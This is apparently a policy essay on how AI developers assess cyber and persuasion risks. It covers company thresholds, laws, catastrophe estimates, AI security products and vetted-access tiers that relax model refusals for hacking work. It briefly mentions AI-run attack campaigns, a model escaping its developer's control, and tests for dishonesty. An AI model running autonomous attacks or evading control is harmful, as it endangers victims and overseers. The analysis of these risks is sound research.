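| Amazon | Threshold, February 2025 | Threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic | Example of a future national security risk, September 2023 | Under investigation, with no formal threshold | Left out as not well enough understood |
| Google DeepMind | Two thresholds, for automated attacks and for help to amateurs, May 2024 | One threshold, for help with high-impact attacks | Threshold added in September 2025 |
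| Meta | Thresholds, February 2025 | Three thresholds | Fraud and scams at scale, listed under cyber |
| Microsoft | Thresholds, February 2025 | Four levels | Phishing and social engineering, listed under cyber |
| OpenAI | Four levels, December 2023 | Two thresholds | Tracked until April 2025 |
| xAI | Listed among malicious uses, February 2025 | Listed among malicious uses | Tests for dishonesty, as a sign of possible loss of control |

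Cyber stayed on all of these lists, but it had a weaker status at Anthropic than the Forum's comparison suggests. The Forum presents enhancing or automating "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as an Anthropic capability threshold. In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025, those words describe a capability the company was still investigating. Anthropic had not decided what level of hacking skill would require stronger safeguards, or what those safeguards would be. It thought they might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same skills.

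Anthropic kept testing its models for hacking even though its policy had no formal threshold for cyber, and there was still none when it disclosed the spying campaign in November 2025. A developer can evidently assess cyber capability routinely without knowing what result would make it act. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy twice, in February and July 2026.

Meta and Microsoft treated some kinds of deception as cyber risks. Meta's third cyber threshold is widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams, which depend on persuading the victim. Microsoft's Medium level covers phishing and social engineering. Both firms covered persuasion that leads to theft or a break-in but left out political persuasion.

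Removing persuasion moved OpenAI closer to its competitors. OpenAI said that updated frameworks from other companies had informed its revision, so it may have been partly imitating them. Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. That weakens the argument that persuasion can't have a threshold.

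### The argument over the removal

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions for Fortune the day after the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI cared mainly about revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion might be extremely dangerous to children, for example, or to people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more broadly that companies might stop prioritizing a risk just as their models were getting close to it.

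Bogen's worry fits the record quite well, because OpenAI's models had reached Medium for persuasion. But that rating doesn't prove that the company removed the category to avoid an inconvenient result. Under the new rules, even a High rating would not have blocked a release if OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient.

The strongest evidence that persuasion deserves testing came later, from AISI. In three experiments published in July 2025, its researchers and their university colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better prompting increased it by as much as 27%. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

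These results show that researchers can measure persuasion on a large scale and find clear differences between models, but not that a model could cause the kind of harm OpenAI's definition requires. People who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot for a study are also easier to reach than voters who are busy with other things.

The experiments support OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion in one respect. If training and prompting matter more than size, a propagandist could make a small open model persuasive, and a test of OpenAI's newest model wouldn't reveal that. Hacking skill, by contrast, has risen steeply from one leading model to the next, so developers learn more by testing each new model for it.

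An anonymous AI safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI defended the removal, telling Goldman and Kahn that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The forum analysis also supported dropping the category, but expressed some concern about manipulation and deception.

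Hacking has defensive uses too, but OpenAI did not treat them as a reason to stop measuring it. The better practical argument is about timing. If a model has dangerous hacking skill, its developer needs to know before release, because one user could do great damage in a few hours. An influence operation usually needs months to build an audience, so developers can often close its accounts before it has one. Monitoring after release would work poorly, though, against a model at the 2023 Critical level for persuasion, because it might persuade people in private conversations that leave no public campaign to find.

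### Cyber and manipulation in the law

When OpenAI made its decision, neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's law on frontier models was final. The code helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament worried that the latest draft had made it voluntary to test models for their ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The final code, published in July 2025, reversed this by requiring developers to assess four risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

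California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, does not name manipulation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a cyberattack could meet California's definition but not OpenAI's.

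The law also limits its cyber clause to attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes help that a model gives to a human hacker. It does cover expert-level help to a person with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the cyber misuse that developers have reported would fall outside the clause, because people were directing the attacks.

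These texts came later, so they can't explain why OpenAI kept cyber in April 2025. Influence seems to have run mainly from developers' frameworks to the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes those frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Once lawmakers had written cyber into the rules, however, a developer could no longer drop it as freely as OpenAI had dropped persuasion.

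The European code also brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published policies. The company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists harmful manipulation as a risk category and defines it to include election interference and influence operations.

OpenAI sets out three tiers of cyber capability in that document, and the top two closely follow High and Critical. It sets out no tiers for manipulation, describes its approach there as "exploratory", and repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

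## The case that cyber does not belong among catastrophic risks

OpenAI probably dropped persuasion because it doubted that persuasion could do severe enough harm. Some critics have the same doubt about hacking. James Lewis, of the Washington think tank CSIS, made their case in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. He wrote that people had been predicting a catastrophic cyberattack since the mid-1990s, but none had ever happened. He counted only events that cause mass casualties and destruction, such as Covid-19, as catastrophes. He argued that most would-be attackers lacked the skill to cause one, and that the few states that had the skill feared retaliation.

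### NotPetya and the bar for severe harm

The usual example of a very damaging cyberattack is NotPetya, malware that the Russian military released in June 2017. It spread from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to at least 65 countries. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

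*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists that figure alongside estimates for 23 other large cyber events since 1998. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, which means at least $200 billion. The table shows how many times larger the two most relevant events would have had to be to meet that threshold.

| Event and estimate | Damage | Multiple needed to reach $200 billion |
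|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, White House figure | $10 billion | 20 |
| NotPetya, in 2025 dollars | $13 billion | 15 |
| NotPetya, top of a RAND range that Johansmeyer rejects as an outlier | $57 billion | 3.5 |
| SoBig, an email worm of 2003, in 2025 dollars | $73 billion | 2.7 |

Even an attack ten times as costly as NotPetya would fall short of catastrophe, based on the White House's estimate of NotPetya's damage. Johansmeyer estimates that all 24 cyber events together cost about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, only slightly more than natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. He concludes that economies can absorb such losses.

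His figures are rough. Many come from popular articles, and for eight events his only source was mi2g, a firm that other experts accused of spreading fear about cyber risks. But if mi2g exaggerated, the true losses were even further below the threshold.

A better reply is that 27 years is a short record. Suppose an attack big enough to meet OpenAI's definition had a 1-in-30 chance each year. There would still be about a 40% chance of going 27 years without one, since (29/30)^27 is roughly 0.4. The lack of such an attack so far is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size, and weaker still if AI is changing what attackers can do.

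The answer also depends on how much damage a policy requires before it counts an incident as catastrophic. Twenty-two of Johansmeyer's 24 events cost at least $1 billion, which is about the threshold for a single incident under California's law on frontier models. If a model repeated one of those events by itself, the incident could count as a catastrophe under that law but not under OpenAI's policy.

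Many smaller cyberattacks can together cause large losses. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, set its threshold for catastrophic economic impact at $20 billion a year. One anonymous commenter in the study said that attacks involving AI already did far more damage than that. If so, the threshold is too low to single out exceptional harm.

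Ordinary break-ins are also becoming more expensive. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, report that the median loss from a breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million in 15 years. Johansmeyer finds the opposite trend among giant outbreaks, with 82% of the losses occurring before 2005. These findings can both be true, but if mi2g exaggerated losses from the early outbreaks it covered, the decline is exaggerated too. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to treat cumulative harm, where a model makes many novices a little more dangerous without enabling any single enormous attack.

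### What a much larger attack would need

NotPetya entered networks through Ukrainian tax software. Axios cites the security firm ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That probably describes infected machines more than money, since six multinational victims, including the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx, lost about $2.3 billion in total. The same malware could have cost many times more if it had been inside a program that most American and European companies run. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote more generally that firms share vulnerabilities, so a threat to one is often a threat to many.

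Shared software isn't enough by itself to cause a catastrophe, however. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Johansmeyer puts the cost at $1.7 billion, and the highest estimate he found was $5.4 billion. The failure was widespread but short, because there was no attacker, the cause was soon clear and CrowdStrike wanted to help. A catastrophe would probably have to last longer. If damage grew in proportion to the number of victims and the days they spent offline, an attacker could do 20 times NotPetya's damage by hitting four times as many victims for five times as long.

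Attacks on infrastructure could do more damage with fewer targets. The insurance market Lloyd's has commissioned two scenarios that would easily meet OpenAI's threshold. The first, from 2015, is a blackout across the north-eastern United States that costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. The second, from 2023, is an attack on a major payments system. Its three versions cost the world between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years, with an average of $3.5 trillion.

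Lloyd's gave the mildest version of the payments attack a 3.3% chance of happening within five years, but also called it a 1-in-30-year event, which would make the five-year chance about 16%. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the British government had also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely. Johansmeyer gives such scenarios little credence because their designers had little history to extrapolate from. They can show what kind of attack would be catastrophic, but not that anyone could carry it out.

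The results of 2026 make part of this easier to imagine. OpenAI's work on Linux showed that models can now find hundreds of flaws in very widely used software, so an attacker could more easily find a way into many organisations at once. But nobody has shown that a model could keep a power grid or a payments system down for weeks.

### Deaths and recovery

Lewis also wrote that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack. Research on hospitals has since made that claim very hard to defend. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used insurance claims to compare each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local market. Attacked hospitals treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week. Deaths among patients already in hospital when an attack began rose by 34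 to 38%, according to the abstract of the published study in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

These deaths don't come close to thousands in one attack. Patient numbers recovered within three weeks, and neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients without any rise in their own death rates. But neighbouring hospitals could not help if one attack disabled all the hospitals in a region.

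The quick recovery supports another objection, that people can restore computers from backups and patch the flaw. *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025) treats this reversibility as a natural limit on losses and contrasts it with repairing hurricane damage. Lewis pointed to the Second World War, when planners expected bombing to destroy production and morale, but people repaired the damage and production resumed.

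Restoring systems takes specialists, and there may not be enough of them. *Rather Than Fearing 'Cyber 9/11,' Prepare for 'Cyber Katrina'* (RAND, 2016) points out that an American paramedic can cross the country to help in a disaster under an agreement that settles pay and liability in advance. No similar agreement then covered a programmer needed to restart a power grid. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents could spread failures across infrastructure faster than people can respond. Agents might also break in again while victims rebuild, although defenders could use agents to rebuild faster.

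Some harm is also permanent, such as a patient's death or the theft of a secret. If a model escaped its developer's control, cleaning the victims' machines would not bring it back under control. OpenAI's criteria don't require harm to be permanent, since harm that people feel at once also qualifies.

The 2026 record provides little evidence for or against the recovery objection. The misuse that developers reported was mostly spying, theft and extortion, and none of it disabled essential services on a large scale. The ability to recover from attacks still seems a good reason to expect most of them to fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

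### Defenders have the same models

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can find it for the software's owner first. Owners have the source code and can search it before release, and developers now give vetted defenders early access to their strongest models. As of November 2026, experts had seen far more flaws found and fixed than exploited, which is what we would expect if defenders find flaws first.

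A patch protects only people who install it. Suppose attackers need ten days to study a new patch and build an exploit for the flaw it fixes. A company that installs patches within five days is safe, and one that takes 30 days is exposed for 20. If AI cuts the attackers' ten days to one, the fast company is exposed for four days and the slow one for 29. Writing patches faster wouldn't help either company, because the delay is in installing them. The automated attack that Google reported in 2026 worked this way.

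The balance between attack and defence therefore varies from victim to victim. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money and old systems. These organisations face attackers who use AI, but they can't absorb AI defences themselves. Hospitals are a good example, because they often run old software and patch it late. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in December 2026 also fits this argument, since the attackers exploited only known weaknesses. The paper extends the argument to countries, which could lose access to frontier models.

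The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that work on defensive AI may shift the balance between attackers and defenders in unpredictable ways, because tools for detecting vulnerabilities can also help attackers. Evidence from 2026 suggests that large software makers have gained a lot from AI, but it is much less reassuring about their customers.

### Dual use and the meaning of a score

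If attackers and defenders need the same skill, a higher test score can't show whether a model will do more harm than good. The Frontier Model Forum admits that setting clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk is "inherently difficult". New flaws appear, old ones disappear, and an ability that looks advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. The overlap between attack and defense is probably the hardest objection to answer with better tests, because the outcome depends on who uses the model and for what.

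Evaluators can concentrate on skills that defenders need less often than attackers, such as hiding from security software. This doesn't fully separate the two groups, because companies hire security testers to hide from their defences. Writing exploits doesn't separate them either, since defenders now do it too.

Biology is also dual use, and developers still measure what models can do in it. The dual-use objection is stronger against using a score alone to decide when to restrict a model than against measuring the capability, because a developer can know that its model is very good at hacking without knowing whether releasing it to everyone would make computers safer. Scores rose in 2026, but the results did not resolve this problem.

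### States could already do this

Russia and China could carry out damaging cyberattacks long before they had language models. Johansmeyer estimates in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* that the cyber catastrophes caused by states cost $40 billion over 26 years. If organisations with large staffs and budgets did no more damage than that, a sceptic can reasonably doubt that access to a chatbot would lead to something worse.

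Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* summarises several explanations from scholars of war for the limited damage from cyber attacks. Rid argued that cyber war will not happen because hacking does not fit the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's classic idea of war. Gartzke thought cyber war would make sense only for a country also ready to face the American military. Smeets called cyber weapons "short-lived" because their ability to do harm fades quickly, whereas a rifle from the 1950s can still kill.

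Rid's argument matters least here, because an attack can be a catastrophe without being a war. Smeets' argument matters more, but AI could undermine it. If a model can find new flaws easily, an attacker can replace each exploit as it stops working. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws until fewer are left to exploit, so whether AI undermines the argument depends partly on how quickly they patch.

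Gartzke and Lewis both rely on governments' fear of retaliation. That fear may restrain states, but Lewis needed a second argument for criminals and other private groups, which he said lacked the skill. He noted that experts had predicted for over a decade that such groups would acquire it within two or three years. In 2026, Anthropic's cases of lone hackers and small groups suggested that the prediction had finally come true, at least for break-ins.

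*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* describes financially motivated attackers as having plenty of technical skill but too few working hours. AI agents would remove that limit. The change would be in how cheaply attacks could be scaled, which OpenAI's criteria count as new.

Skilled attackers may still have no motive to cause a catastrophe. Lewis thought criminals would see almost no money in one, and the misuse of 2026 does not contradict him, since the attackers mostly wanted data, ransoms or publicity. But deterrence and greed offer less reassurance when the damage is accidental, as when malware spreads further than its makers intended or a model acts without anyone's permission. The Hugging Face breach had no human attacker for a government to deter. It was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it weakens any argument that relies only on what human attackers want.

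### What cyber tests leave out

A critic can accept that cyberattacks might be catastrophic and still doubt that developers are measuring the danger. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of the networking company Cisco, argued in early 2025 that capability tests cover only part of what a risk assessment needs. They set out three steps:

1. **Identify the hazard.** State exactly how an attacker would misuse the model, for instance to research victims or debug malware.
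2. **Estimate how often it will happen.** This depends on how well the model does the task, and also on whether attackers will adopt it. They are more likely to if it cuts costs, lets them attack many targets at once, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection.
3. **Estimate the consequences.** These depend on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people become able to attack.

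Phishing has been used as an example of how far ability and adoption can diverge. Language models write good phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, so the difficulty of writing emails had apparently not been what held scammers back. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit body, did see a sudden drop that March, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free internet addresses.

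The main case study was a chatbot that answers an attacker's technical questions. It used 100 realistic, neutrally phrased requests, such as how to search a Linux machine for passwords and similar strings. The three models tested complied with 90 to 99% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 answered slightly more than half correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a third correctly.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, though the models might look dangerous from those scores alone, because a chatbot helps people learn known methods faster but doesn't let a complete novice carry out an attack or an expert attack hundreds of targets. The study was small and didn't cover getting into a network or moving between machines. They also rated adoption and impact by judgement, without measurements.

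That rating is now out of date. They warned that automating the later stages of a ransomware attack would save a lot of labour and increase the risk, and the agents in Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 cases saved that much. Their method has held up better than the rating, since developers still publish many more capability scores than estimates of how many attackers will use a model or how much harm they will do.

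The paper includes one counterargument, that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so it makes sense to test widely and early. Later events support this argument. Cyber scores rose before attackers began using agents to run whole campaigns, so the tests gave some warning.

### Putting probabilities on a threshold

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to connect test scores to harm in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They criticized developers' thresholds for treating a model as safe on one side of a line and dangerous on the other. Comparing each new model with earlier AI, instead of with what people could do without AI, can also make a steadily growing danger look normal.

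A few developers have set numerical thresholds. Magic, an AI company, chose a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI's 2023 framework proposed a threshold of doubling hackers' productivity on key tasks, but the company later removed it, and the Berkeley team could not find out why.

The team's complaint about severity is nearly the opposite of Lewis's. They think developers focus too much on spectacular attacks, such as a model breaking into a company's fully patched systems by itself, and may overlook gradual improvements in everyday methods that also shift the balance towards attackers.

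They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Each node is a variable with a set of possible states, whose probabilities add up to one. Arrows show which nodes influence which. Each influenced node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states in the nodes that influence it. When new evidence changes one node, software recalculates the others.

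For phishing, the nodes include how convincing the messages are, how well the model writes, who the attacker is, how often defences catch the messages and how quickly defenders adapt. A toy version with invented numbers needs only two of these. The table gives the chance that a phishing message succeeds.

| | Weak email filter | Strong email filter |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing message | 10% | 2% |
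| Unconvincing message | 4% | 0.5% |

Suppose half of all messages are convincing and a fifth of filters are weak. A convincing message then succeeds 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% of the time and an unconvincing one 1.2%, so the overall rate is 2.4%. If a new model makes 90% of messages convincing, the rate rises to about 3.4%. If defenders respond by halving the share of weak filters, it falls to 2.6%. A test of the model's writing would have detected only the first change. The network can also be used to infer the likely causes of a successful attack, or to find which defence would reduce the risk most.

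*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had applied quantitative modelling to nine cyber risks a month earlier, and called its results tentative. The Berkeley team acknowledges that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, experts disagree, and security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to sell products. Nobody has a record of intolerable attacks to check a network's predictions against. A network's makers must also keep revising it as attackers change their methods.

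The Frontier Model Forum sees a similar trade-off. Thresholds based on risk measure the right thing, but developers can't yet estimate risk reliably, so most use thresholds based on capability. That is a practical reason to keep testing models' hacking ability, but those tests can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

Even if a network produced a better estimate, such as a 2% yearly chance of a $200 billion attack, somebody would still have to decide whether that risk was acceptable. Jackson and colleagues point out that the people who would suffer from such attacks have little say in the decision.

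## The market for AI security tools as a reason to measure hacking skill

A developer that sells AI security tools now has a reason to measure its models' hacking skill, even if it doubts that a cyberattack could be catastrophic. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer products that find vulnerabilities and suggest patches. A company has to know how well its model finds flaws before it can sell that service, so testing the same skill for safety should take little extra work. It can also use a high score to advertise the product. If this incentive helped to keep cyber in frontier assessment, one would expect developers to use similar tests for both purposes and to be less eager to measure dangerous capabilities that have no market.

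### From research projects to products

Google's tools began as research. McDade (2025), in *Google DeepMind Unveils AI Agent That Finds and Fixes Code Vulnerabilities*, calls Big Sleep, which searched SQLite for flaws, the first AI agent to prevent a cyberattack. In October 2025 Google announced CodeMender, which also writes patches. It had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, according to ICAI's *DeepMind Unveils “CodeMender”*. Business customers could try it from 21 July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, quote staff at Salesforce, Robinhood and Palo Alto Networks praising it. Google reserved a version that runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialized cybersecurity model, for governments and trusted partners.

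OpenAI launched Aardvark, a bug-finding agent built on GPT-5, as a private beta in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that it found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. The following March, OpenAI renamed it Codex Security and opened it to several groups of paying ChatGPT customers, free for the first month. OpenAI reported that the tool had scanned 1.2 million code changes in the previous 30 days and produced 792 critical findings. The number of repairs is more informative, because the tool generated those findings itself. By mid-April it had contributed to fixing over 3,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

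Anthropic released Claude Code Security, its first product for security teams, on 20 February 2026. Leavitt, in *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Security*, reports that shares in security companies fell sharply as investors wondered whether AI agents would replace existing tools. Hundreds of organisations tried the preview. The product was renamed Claude Security for its public beta, which opened with praise from DoorDash and other users. Since 21 August its scans have run on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Customers pay their ordinary rate for tokens and no separate fee, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

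None of these announcements gives revenue from security products. The closest statement is in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), which reports that Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity had attracted new business customers.

### One skill, measured for two purposes

Anthropic's own account of its first security product is the clearest evidence for this incentive. In *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), Anthropic says the product built on more than a year of research by its Frontier Red Team into Claude's hacking ability. The team had entered Claude in capture-the-flag contests and used it to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. On a sales page for security buyers, Anthropic also says its model ranks first on CyberGym, a benchmark of vulnerability discovery.

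The overlap at Google extends to its staff. Four Flynn, head of security at Google DeepMind, co-wrote both the lab's 2025 summary of how it tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), which announced CodeMender.

OpenAI has gone further and trained models for a skill it treats as dangerous in its safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated High for cyber and the first it directly trained to find vulnerabilities. Six months later, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and presented the model's exploit-writing scores and safety rating alongside a customer's endorsement.

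The same announcement shows why a product test can't fully replace a safety test. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built from, when OpenAI graded them on finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI thought this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. That difference would matter to a customer but not to an attacker. OpenAI still had to pay experts to find out whether its later model Astra could break into hardened systems, so having a product reduces the cost of safety testing but doesn't eliminate it.

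AI security products also came too late to be the reason developers first put cyber on their lists of capabilities to evaluate. OpenAI began evaluating cyber capability in 2023, and it dropped persuasion from its list about six months before it launched Aardvark. Meta published its first cyber test suites while giving its Llama models away. Developers had some commercial interest from the start, because they were already selling help with programming, and models that program well tend to hack better. The security products probably matter more to the expansion of testing in 2026.

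### How trusted access works

GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating brought stronger safeguards, which can also block honest security work. On the day it released the model, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users, so the capability threshold now also separated what OpenAI offered to everyone from what it offered only to vetted users.

The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's instructions take an individual applicant through these steps:

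1. **Secure the account.** The applicant needs a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI disables password sign-in, so a thief can't take over the account with a stolen password.
2. **Prove identity.** When the programme expanded in April, a company called Persona processed a photo of the applicant's government ID, according to Willison (2026).
3. **Wait for a decision.** OpenAI considers who the applicant is and what work they plan to do. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.
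4. **Turn it on.** Approval changes nothing until the user switches Daybreak on for a request. The model then refuses less, but only for systems the user owns or has permission to test.

OpenAI monitors what approved users do, and its normal data retention still applies to them. Anthropic requires participants in its *Cyber Verification Program* to accept data retention, though some organisations are exempt. The scheme has had three tiers since October 2026.

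| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals in defensive work on several general models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Exploit development and penetration testing, with special cyber models and Astra |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
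| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Applicants for the higher tiers must provide much more evidence. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house hackers must have passed background checks, and the company must document its security programme and its testers' credentials. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Even approved users may not use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or election interference.

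These customers get a model that is both skilled and more willing to help with hacking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) says that GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained mainly to be more willing, and that OpenAI didn't expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, or 2% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95%. When Meta tested seven models from several developers in 2023, it treated their average compliance rate of 53% as a safety warning. OpenAI presented 95% as an improvement, which it is for a vetted penetration tester.

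Both companies also sell the results of hacking skill without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic is working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products, so that a customer would receive a patch or an alert but could not ask the model for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with partners including Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike.

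Vetting gives the developers a good deal of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model it had withheld from the public, and that more than 200 companies and governments had access by June. Acceptance is now company news, as in Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026), which reports one security firm's entry into Anthropic's programme.

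### Pathogens and persuasion

Anthropic's verification programme relaxes only its cyber safeguards and keeps its biology safeguards on in every tier. This difference is weak evidence about the market, since nobody would expect a programme for security staff to serve biologists, and drug companies do pay for skill in biology.

The better reason to think cyber is different is that customers want capabilities close to the dangerous ones. A drug company wants a medicine, while biology safety tests measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which no lawful customer wants to buy. A security firm may want a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and producing one is close to the skill that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes.

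Market demand makes it harder to explain how persuasion has been treated. Advertisers and political campaigns spend heavily on changing what people do and believe, and a French advertising agency ran one of the influence operations Anthropic uncovered in 2026. Yet OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether and kept nuclear risks as a research category, the opposite of what we would expect if paying customers were enough to keep a capability under test.

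One possible answer is that a company that buys a vulnerability scanner is protecting its own software, whereas an advertiser is buying influence over other people. A developer can therefore boast about a cyber score to the people it affects, but boasting that its chatbot changes minds would alarm the chatbot's users. OpenAI also gives up some of the market for persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. This answer works only if reputation matters as well as market size, so market size explains less than it first seemed to.

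### When customers lost access in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its strongest kind of model, to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 passed risky cyber and biology questions to a weaker model. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

Security teams that had been using Mythos to look for flaws and test new defences had to stop. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that this reduced the time defenders had before attackers mastered similar models (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). She also said that a ban on foreign nationals would have been awkward even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans, because security companies hire engineers from all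 over the world.

More than a hundred executives and researchers signed a letter asking the government to relent. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who led the effort, said officials had worried that Fable could produce a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a vulnerability is real. The signers argued that other models could do this too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

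That argument counts against the ban, but it also weakens the signatories' complaint about losing Fable, since defenders could have used the same substitutes. Their case was stronger for Mythos. Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack, so their users couldn't easily replace them. Many of the signatories worked for security companies with a commercial interest in regaining access. Early coverage reported lost time and uncertainty, but no break-in that the missing models would have prevented.

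Within two weeks, the administration told Anthropic it could offer Mythos 5 again to a limited group of approved organisations. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high token costs and changing access rules already kept smaller companies from using the best models consistently, though the experts it consulted thought these companies could defend themselves without those models.

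The episode also gave developers a reason to keep quiet about high cyber scores, despite the commercial incentive to publicise them. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might think twice about releasing its next model, for fear that a similar order would lose it billions in revenue. An unnamed lawyer asked Bloomberg Government why a developer would keep cooperating with government tests if it thought they were inaccurate and could lead to a ban.

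### Are the warnings marketing?

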